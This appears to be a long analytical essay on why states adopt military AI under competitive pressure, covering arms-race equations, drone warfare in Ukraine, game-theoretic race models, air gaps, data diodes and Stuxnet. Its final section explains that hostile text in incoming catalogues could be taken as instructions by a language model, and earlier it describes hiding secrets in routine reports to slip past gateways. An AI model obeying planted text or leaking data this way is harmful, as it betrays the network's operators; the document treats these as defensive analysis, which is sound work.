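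Suppose two identical countries each spend 20 and have grievances that add 10 to their spending every year. In the stable case, each country also adds 0.2 for every unit the other spends and subtracts 0.4 for every unit it spends itself. In the first year, each adds 10 for its grievances and 4 for the other's spending, then subtracts 8 for its own, so its spending rises to 26. In the unstable case, the 0.2 and 0.4 are swapped. Each country adds 10 and 8 and subtracts 4, so its spending rises to 34.

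| Year | Stable case | Unstable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 26 | 34 |
| 5 | 40 | 124 |
| 10 | 47 | 383 |
| 20 | 50 | 2,634 |

Goodwill does not always prevent a race. In the unstable case, if the grievance term changes from 10 to −10, which represents goodwill, two countries that each spend 40 will gradually disarm, but they will race if they each start at 60.

Richardson compared his equations with the spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The two sides' combined spending rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases were close to what the equations predicted. However, many other formulas would fit just four increases. The equations also leave out foresight. Richardson said they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". No country's spending could follow the unstable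 column for twenty years, because some country would run out of money, negotiate or go to war.

### Measuring a Red Queen contest

Neil Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, tried to measure escalation in real fighting. They looked at the gaps between days on which insurgents killed soldiers of the American-led coalitions in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They fitted the gaps to a progress curve, a formula that engineers had used to describe how factories get faster with practice:

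τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the nth gap, and b is the rate of escalation. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth gap is about 32 days and the hundredth is 10 days. If b is 1, the hundredth gap is one day. If b is negative, the attacks become rarer.

Johnson and colleagues interpreted b as the result of a contest between insurgents (the "Red Queen") and coalition forces (the "Blue King"). The further ahead the insurgents get, the faster they can attack. If both sides adapt equally well, the insurgents' lead doesn't grow and b is zero. If the lead moves forwards and backwards in many unrelated steps, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps, so b is about 0.5.

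The formula describes how quickly attacks become more frequent, but not why. The gaps between attacks might shorten because insurgents have learned to build better bombs, there are more insurgents, or the army is sending out more patrols. Aaron Clauset and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found a similar acceleration among terrorist groups and attributed it mainly to the groups' growth. The formula would be even harder to apply to governments adopting AI in peacetime, because there is no regular event to count.

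### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly adaptation can happen. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee in 2024 that the American satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shell at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time in Ukraine, but only 6 per cent of the time after six weeks of Russian adaptation. He estimated that a new weapon there stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks.

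Small attack drones went through several such rounds. A pilot normally steers the drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Russia and Ukraine both learned to jam the radio link. Drone crews changed frequencies, and the jammers then covered more of them. In 2024 Russian units began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine soon made its own. But the cable is heavy, limits the drone's range and can snag.

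Another solution was to have the drone do part of the pilot's job. The pilot picks a target, and a small processor on the drone uses the camera to follow it for the last stretch of the flight, when jamming is usually worst. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven. Such figures come largely from people who build or use the systems, and the success rate would fall if Russia found a good countermeasure.

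This is strong evidence that one side's adoption can force the other's, because each step responded to something that had just stopped working. It is weaker evidence that everyone ends up where they started. The land front moved relatively little through several generations of drones, but there were many other reasons for that. Positions at sea did change. Scharre credits Ukraine with neutralising Russia's Black Sea fleet using explosive drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars and sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions.

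The contest also produced AI that needs fewer connections. A drone that can finish its attack alone has no radio link for an enemy to jam, at least in its last moments. The drones over Ukraine therefore support the claim that competition pushes states to adopt AI, but not the claim that useful AI has to open up a closed system.

Other armies are watching the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. But according to Scharre, even in Ukraine people still controlled most drones remotely in late 2025.

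### China after the Gulf War

China came under the same pressure in peacetime after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's defeated army had used many weapons of Soviet and Chinese design that were similar to China's own. In January 1993 China's leaders adopted a new military strategy, under which the armed forces were to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. In *Active Defense* (2019), the political scientist Taylor Fravel traced this decision through Chinese documents. He concluded that the Gulf War had changed Chinese leaders' understanding of how countries would fight, but that they could act on it only because the Communist Party's leadership was united at the time.

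In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during a crisis, and China could do little about it. By 2004 China's strategy had shifted to war under "informationized" conditions, in which networks link sensors, commanders and weapons. At the end of 2015 China began a large reorganisation that replaced its seven military regions with five joint commands. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligentized" warfare, which relies on AI, was on the horizon, and in 2020 China made intelligentization an official goal.

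American plans influenced this last step. In 2014 the US Department of Defense announced the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use autonomy and other new technology to preserve an advantage that China and Russia were eroding. China was itself responding to the United States. Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers had studied the American programme closely.

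The best public evidence of what China then bought is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University. They found 343 contracts related to AI among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. They estimated that China's armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems, much of it on intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles and maintenance.

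Fravel's evidence is much stronger than similar purchases at similar times because it connects a decision to a rival's performance. But the Chinese case looks more like Waltz's copying than Richardson's spiral, because China's official defence budget grew by more than 10 per cent in most years after 1989, while American spending fell for much of the 1990s. China's reforms also took decades, whereas Ukrainian and Russian engineers took weeks to respond to each other.

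### Whether the competition is an arms race

Scharre borrowed his strict definition of an arms race from Michael Wallace, who put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and arms-race growth at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 per cent. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applied this standard to military AI. One estimate put American military research spending on AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also objected to the word "arms", because AI is more like electricity than a missile. In his 2025 interview he called the contest an "adoption competition" and put AI's share of the American defence budget at roughly 1 per cent.

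More recent budgets are mixed evidence of an arms race. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, or 1.3 per cent of a total of about $1 trillion. Compared with the $5 billion of 2020, that is growth of about 18 per cent a year before inflation, which would be well within Wallace's range for an arms race. But the 2026 figure includes buying drones, while the 2020 figure counts only research. Wallace's test also applies to total military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that total spending grew in 2024 by 5.7 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Russia. By Wallace's standard, Russia's wartime build-up qualifies much more easily than the competition between the United States and China.

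One reply to Scharre is that budgets are a poor measure of competition in software, because a targeting program, unlike a battleship, may cost very little and still change how an army fights. Scharre accepts that AI spending is hard to count and that the biologists' broader meaning of "arms race" could fit a contest in speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if rivals' fully automated weapons made decisions, even bad ones, faster than its own human-machine teams.

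The five-step argument requires only that states adopt AI because their rivals do, whether or not this is called an arms race. Scharre accepts that they do and regards it as a serious risk. But his figures weaken the idea that countries are ruining themselves to keep up. AI spending is around 1 per cent of the budget by his count, so any serious harm from competing is unlikely to be financial and would have to come from accidents, insecure systems or a loss of control.

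### Racing against an imagined lead

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimates projected as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now put the number of Soviet missiles at four.

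The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw much of the build-up, admitted in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have led to a smaller arsenal. The Soviet Union built up too, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Fear was only one cause of the American missile buildup. The US government knew by late 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, and the historian Desmond Ball later argued that bargaining with Congress and the air force strongly influenced the number of Minutemen. Khrushchev's bluff also contributed by encouraging the mistaken belief in a gap, and the Soviet Union then had to respond to the buildup.

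In Richardson's equations, such a mistake can sharply raise both countries' spending. In the stable example above, each country's spending settles at 50. If each believes the other spends one and a half times what it really does, both settle at 100. If each believes the other spends more than twice what it really does, spending never settles.

Similar mistakes may be harder to correct with AI, because satellite photographs can't show whether one country's drone software is better than another's. Scharre suggested to Rodriguez that fighting might be the only sure way to compare two such programs. He also observed that people often overestimate what AI can do. The result might resemble what happened with poison gas in the First World War. According to Scharre, Germany developed the gas partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and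 neither side gained much.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics argue that talk of an AI race helps to cause one. As examples of such talk in the United States, Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission, which in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and President Trump, who claimed that whoever wins AI wins.

Abiri argues that officials and companies use this language at home to portray safety rules as helping the enemy. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Companies have a reason to exaggerate the threat because doing so helps them avoid oversight, and politicians have one because it gives them a simple story.

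Scharre is more concerned about listeners abroad. If American officials keep saying that speed is everything, rivals may conclude that the United States is cutting back on testing and cut back on their own. This is plausible, but Scharre argues it from the logic of the security dilemma and does not document a case in which a speech caused a rival to speed up. He also sympathizes with the officials, because many of them are trying to get a slow bureaucracy to move, and dwelling on the dangers of AI could make that harder.

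Defenders of the race language can reply that it describes an existing competition. China changed its strategy in 1993 because of a war its leaders had watched, long before anyone gave speeches about an AI race, and Russian and Ukrainian engineers adapted to jammed drones rather than to rhetoric. Talk probably matters most when a rival's capabilities are hard to observe. Soldiers at the front can see that a drone has stopped working, but a government trying to judge a rival's secret software has little besides talk to rely on.

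## Why a state might knowingly accept a less secure system

A rival's progress can make a government want an AI system, but the government still has good reason to refuse one that would let intruders into its networks. A simple game with invented numbers shows how fear of the rival can outweigh that reason.

Two states each decide whether to adopt a new system. A state that adopts alone gains 3 from its stronger position, and its rival loses 3. If both adopt, these effects cancel out. Each adopter also bears an expected breach loss of 2, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. Each cell of the table gives A's result and then B's:

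| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A adopts** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by holding back. If B adopts, A gets −2 by adopting and −3 by holding back. Adopting is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both adopt and each gets −2, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

If L is the expected breach loss, adopting changes a state's result by 3 − L whatever its rival does. A state therefore does better by adopting as long as L is below 3. Within that range, a less secure system increases the damage without deterring adoption. At a breach loss of 2.9, both states adopt and lose 2.9 each, while at 3.1 neither adopts or loses anything.

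### Own cost and shared cost

In this game, the state that adopts the system bears the entire loss from a breach. Suppose a more dangerous system does 4 units of expected harm. If all 4 fall on the adopter, it loses more than the 3 units it gains by adopting, so neither state adopts.

Now suppose that half the harm falls on the rival, as it might in an accidental war. Each state counts only the 2 units it would suffer from its own system, so both adopt. Each then suffers 2 from its own system and 2 from its rival's, and ends up at −4. The system is as harmful as before, but the states no longer have enough reason to avoid it.

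A loss that a state would bear alone therefore deters it more than a loss of the same total size shared with other states. But a government will still accept such a loss if it values its position more.

The game assumes that the gain from getting ahead equals the loss from falling behind. If falling behind instead means a loss of 6, while getting ahead still gains 3, a breach loss of 4 produces two stable outcomes, one where both states adopt and one where both hold back. Neither state wants to adopt if the other holds back, but if the other adopts, each would rather adopt too and get −4 than be left behind at −6. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above two-thirds. This is the security dilemma again, but here a state accepts a weaker defence to insure itself against falling behind.

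### Why an own cost may not be enough

Governments sometimes openly accept heavy losses on their own side. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. Some of these deaths would have happened in any air force training so many new pilots. But the losses were publicly known, and the government carried on because losing the war would have been worse.

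How much security a state will give up depends on how much it thinks a lead is worth, and it may be wrong about that. Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. If he is right that AI leads disappear within months, the game sets the gain from a lead too high. If that gain were 1 rather than 3, and the loss from falling behind were only 1, a breach loss of 2 would be enough to stop both states from adopting.

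A government may also underestimate the loss of security, because the benefits of a new system are often easier to see than its weaknesses. A successful drone strike produces video the same day, while a spy who copies files from a network tries to go unnoticed. In the Second World War, the German navy directed its submarines by radio, using the Enigma cipher machine, and could see how well this helped them gather against convoys. The Allies were secretly reading many of the messages, but when submarine losses aroused suspicion, German inquiries concluded that the cipher was sound.

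In the game, a state that notices only half its breaches would judge a true loss of 4 to be 2, so it would adopt a system that it would have refused if it had known the true loss. Strictly speaking, this state does not accept the weakness knowingly, though its leaders may know that they are guessing at the loss.

The people who make the decision may also not be the people who suffer from it. Suppose the expected loss of 4 is spread evenly over ten years, and the minister who approves the system has three years left in office. Only 1.2 of the loss falls within the minister's term, but the minister may get most of the credit for modernising the armed forces. The contractor is paid on delivery, and the staff who run the network deal with the intruders. Economists call this moral hazard. It can arise even when everyone judges the danger correctly, because the people acting for the state have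 different interests from the state itself.

Hidden losses and moral hazard are plausible but much harder to establish than the value of relative position, because the evidence would be in private calculations and undiscovered breaches. The main formal models of risky races mostly leave them out. In these models, each competitor is a single decision-maker that knows the odds and chooses whether to take the risk anyway.

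### A race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which many later models build on, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

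The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has to weigh two effects of cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε:

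- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/µ.
- Its AI is more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. With n equal teams this happens 1/n of the time, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

s = µ/(en)

If µ is larger than en, they take full precautions. With two teams, µ = 1 and the highest enmity, s is one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. The following table gives the chance of disaster in this case and several others, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

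| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, because losing matters less. A larger µ also makes it safer, because skill then counts for more and teams gain less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

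Teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will do the same to stay ahead.

This result may not hold for states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information can also calm a race, because a state that learns it is far behind may give up. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German bomb, although Germany never came close to making one.

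The precipice model has a single finish line, and its only danger is one that everyone shares. Military adoption of AI is different because a state that is second to field a targeting system can still use it. A smaller advantage from coming first would have the same effect as lower enmity in the model's formula, so teams would take more precautions.

### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is closer to the problem of military adoption because it deals with states and with deployment. It is a working paper, and its results come from a model rather than data on past races. In the model, two states are learning about a technology that would give a decisive advantage to the first to use it successfully. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to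 win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits may learn more, and one that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

Stafford and colleagues give a nuclear example of this trade-off. President Eisenhower secretly authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion if they could not reach him. This made a successful defence more likely, but he knew it also increased the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

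One might expect states to be most reckless when they are level. In the model, the most reckless state can be one that is behind but still has a realistic chance. Some invented numbers make the reason clearer. Suppose that losing the race costs a state 60 and a disaster costs it 100. Deploying early brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the chance of winning depends on the state's position:

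| Position | Chance of winning by waiting | Chance of winning by deploying early | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of deploying early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 2% | 5% | 58.8 | 61 |
| A little behind | 10% | 40% | 54 | 40 |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 30 | 34 |

Only the state that is a little behind does better by deploying early. The state that is far behind has little to gain from the gamble, and the state that is level has a good chance without it. If the loss from defeat were 20 instead of 60, even the state that is a little behind would wait, because its expected loss would be 18 if it waited and 20 if it deployed early.

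In the full model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly concludes that a capable laggard cuts corners on safety when enmity is high, so the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, because if a disaster would hit both, the leader may rush to finish the race before the laggard causes one.

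In an extension of the model, the disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology, so the leader has no reason to rush to prevent its rival's disaster. The main results still hold because a state is still worse off if it loses to its rival. In the formal literature, this extension is the closest match to a state weakening its own network. As in the two-state game, the risk of harm to itself can fail to keep a state from racing, even when both states know the risks.

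All this depends on waiting being worthwhile. In the main model, a patient state can eventually master the technology and remove the danger. A state has less reason to wait if new versions keep arriving with new weaknesses, as often happens with software. When Stafford and colleagues removed the perfectly safe level from the model, the results were largely similar, but a state that waited could still deploy any given version more safely later.

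A leader might also be able to trade for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### How safer technology can increase the danger

In a technology race, making a system safer can lead a state to take more risk, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster and lose some or all of the safety the brakes should have provided. This is known as risk compensation. Suppose a state's most powerful system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the state uses a weaker one with a 5 per cent chance. If engineers reduce the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent, the state may decide that it is safe enough and switch to it, more than doubling the risk the state runs.

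Stafford and colleagues consider a case in which one state leads and enmity is fairly low. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both use the more modest version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Reducing that risk from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions then lower the danger, because the states have no riskier option left to switch to.

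Risk compensation differs from moral hazard because the state bears the same share of any harm as before. It matters less between bitter enemies, who may use the most dangerous version anyway, so making a system safer is more likely to help in their case.

These figures assume that the two states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour. If each expects the worst of the other, they may deploy the powerful version even at levels of risk where mutual caution was possible. A small safety improvement can be harmful if it makes a dangerous system barely acceptable, but a large enough one is still beneficial, so the result doesn't imply that safety research is a bad idea in general.

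### Whether a worse disaster restrains anyone

A state will not adopt a less secure system if the cost to itself is large enough. It is less clear whether a large cost shared with other states would also deter it, and two models from 2026 have opposite results.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the size of a shared disaster may not affect a state's decision to deploy AI. Suppose that deploying an AI system first is worth 10 to a state, and that deployment by any state brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100 to every state. A state that deploys first expects 10 − 20, or −10. A state that lets its rival deploy first expects −20, because the disaster would harm it too. It therefore deploys, though it would have preferred that nobody did. If the disaster were worth −200, the figures would be −30 and −40, and deploying first would still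 be better by 10.

The expected harm from a disaster is the same whether a competitor deploys first or holds back, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because everyone's expected loss from deployment increases while the incentive to go first stays the same.

The cost of a disaster cancels out only if the states share it. If the disaster hit only the state that deployed, that state would compare −10 with 0 and hold back. Tan therefore proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Tan's other remedy is to share the winner's prize, so that coming first matters less.

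Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work). In their model, two states each choose whether to race, with a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI, or to pause. If losing control would be harmful enough, each state does best by pausing even if the other races. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the state that is ahead may pause while the one behind races. If the harm would be small compared with the advantage of winning, both race, especially when neither is ahead.

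The disagreement is largely about what a state achieves by holding back. Tan argues that the race is already under way and the rival will deploy anyway, so going first replaces the rival's risk with the state's own and leaves the total danger unchanged. But if both states' systems would be dangerous, a second deployment adds to the danger. In the numerical example above, two independent 20 per cent risks make a 36 per cent chance of disaster. The second state would add an expected loss of 16 to win a prize of 10, so it would do better to stay out. Tan also notes that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a high enough cost makes restraint stable, covers the decision whether to start a race, while Tan's own model covers a race that has begun.

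Neither model shows which situation governments are in. Roussel and colleagues stress that behaviour depends on how bad leaders *think* a loss of control would be, and argue that concern is rising. Their evidence includes public polls and a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures. These reflect the views of researchers and voters rather than the officials who would order a pause. Two of the paper's writers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

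### Races between companies

Two other models from 2026 concern companies building more powerful AI rather than adopting it, so they apply to military adoption only by analogy.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. A firm's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's AI improves. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

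Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, which measures how quickly a disaster would be likely to happen in an all-out race. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Above 1, all-out racing is unstable, and it is stable for both firms to advance at the same speed as safety research. Between 0.5 and 1, both patterns are stable, so the same two firms could race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do.

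In this model, a large shared danger restrains competitors because each firm watches the other and responds. If one firm slows down, its rival may slow down too, since a disaster would ruin both. In Tan's model, by contrast, slowing down only lets the rival go first.

In the model, two kinds of safety improvement have opposite effects on racing. If engineers make it less dangerous to get ahead of safety research, the effective hazard falls and firms may start racing, much as in risk compensation. Speeding up safety research discourages racing. When that research advances at nine-tenths of the firms' top speed, the thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up little growth by keeping pace with it.

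Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with the precipice model about the effect of information. In their model, firms find it harder to hold back if each can hide its latest AI for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the precipice model, teams choose their precautions only once, so having more information can lead them to take more risks but can't help them enforce restraint. States adopting military AI make many decisions over many years, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a state can hide its systems for much longer than a company that needs to sell them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not test this.

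Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI labs to separate how much of the hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring harm to others. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main example, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 4 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

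The share of that difference in risk attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference, which suggests that relative position is the main cause of reckless racing. The contest's share is smaller if each lab is first made to bear all the harm it causes. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference, or 44 per cent when Gan starts with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

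The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that they are not estimates. He also assumed that the labs spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model can therefore show how the two motives interact under those assumptions, but not how strong either is in a real company, let alone a defence ministry.

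Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. In the two-state game, a state that holds back alone gains nothing, because its rival adopts either way.

### How people play a race

None of these models measures what states do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to a behavioural test. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing companies. The experiment is useful here because all the risk fell on the player who took it.

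In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The leader at the end won 100 points, which tied players shared. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game.

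Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 per cent and 7 if it was 90 per cent. Players often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which nearly doubled the odds for a player who was level with their opponent and had just played Safe. This finding comes from an analysis planned after the main predictions had failed, so it needs to be replicated, but it fits the idea that people match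 a rival's risks even when they alone would bear the consequences of their own.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

The experiment's participants played for points on a website. Unlike a government, they did not have military advisers, answer to voters or hold secrets they could lose. A defence ministry might be more careful because it has experts and more at stake, or less careful because the people deciding would not suffer the consequences of a breach. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

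## What AI opens up in a system built to be isolated

The models of racing take the loss from a breach as given. In an isolated system, that loss depends on the kind of isolation and on how many new paths across it an AI system needs.

### Air gaps, diodes and guarded gateways

An air gap keeps out remote intruders but doesn't protect against what people bring inside, such as a memory stick, a visiting engineer's laptop or a machine that someone tampered with at the factory. Updating by hand is also slow, which is one reason isolated systems often run old software with known flaws.

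A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source only at one end and a light sensor only at the other, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. A power station might point a diode outwards so that office staff can see its readings but cannot send anything back. An intelligence agency might point one inwards so that news reports can enter its secret network but secrets cannot leave.

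*Diodes* (2025), by New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, explains that a diode makes it much harder to use one path both to launch an attack and to extract information. But a diode that only lets data in passes a malicious file as readily as a harmless one. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, makes this point, saying that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data.

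Some networks need traffic in both directions. A gateway that engineers call a cross-domain solution inspects data passing between networks with different levels of secrecy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends blocking everything by default and passing only data that fits the rules for known good data. This works best with simple formats. A rule can easily check that a temperature reading is a number between −40 and 60, but a ten-page report is much harder to check.

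Complex files leaving a secret network can also carry hidden secrets. Suppose someone inside writes "start" in a routine report to mean 1 and "begin" to mean 0. Each report leaks one bit, so 256 reports could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that there are practically endless ways to hide data like this, and that a gateway can only slow such leaks.

| Barrier | What it stops | What can still get through |
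|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Attackers who need a network connection | Anything that people carry in or out |
| Outward diode | Attacks sent in through the link | Secrets going out |
| Inward diode | Secrets going out through the link | Malicious files coming in |
| Guarded gateway | Data that breaks its rules | Malicious data that fits the rules, and slow hidden leaks |

### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

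Stuxnet was a malicious program aimed at the centrifuges in Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Langner (2013) used the program's code and photographs and film of the plant to reconstruct how it worked.

The earliest known version of Stuxnet, from 2007, could not spread by itself. Someone had to install it on an engineer's computer, or an engineer had to open an infected file, perhaps from a USB stick. According to Langner, the attackers targeted contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but regularly connected their laptops to its most important equipment. A later version spread by itself through USB sticks and trusted networks. Contractors carried it to their other clients, and it eventually infected about 100,000 computers around the world.

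The later version of Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges by changing their speed. It raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Any display that took its readings from the infected controllers would have shown the normal speed throughout.

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by two years, but the damage is uncertain because outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected, and the centrifuge problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had other causes.

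Once inside the air-gapped network, Stuxnet needed no orders from its makers. Saboteurs who know the equipment in advance need only a way in, whereas spies also have to get stolen files out. The air gap still made the attack expensive. Langner thinks that developing Stuxnet took the resources of a state, including a working copy of part of the plant for tests, and that more than half the development cost was spent on hiding the attack.

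### Following an AI model into the network

Suppose an army keeps its vehicle maintenance records on an isolated network and wants an AI agent to predict which parts will fail and order replacements. The agent may need five channels.

The first opening is incoming data. The mechanics' records are already inside the system, but suppliers' catalogues and safety notices come from outside. Older software would store and display a strange sentence in a catalogue, while a language model might treat it as an instruction. By adding a model, the army could therefore make an existing channel more dangerous without adding new connections. A gateway helps little because its rules can check a catalogue's format but can't reliably predict how a sentence will affect a model.

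The isolated system also has to take in updates to the model. The NCSC lists software updates among the ways malicious code can contaminate a trusted network. A model is harder to inspect than most software because it consists largely of billions of numbers that no inspector can read to see how it will behave.

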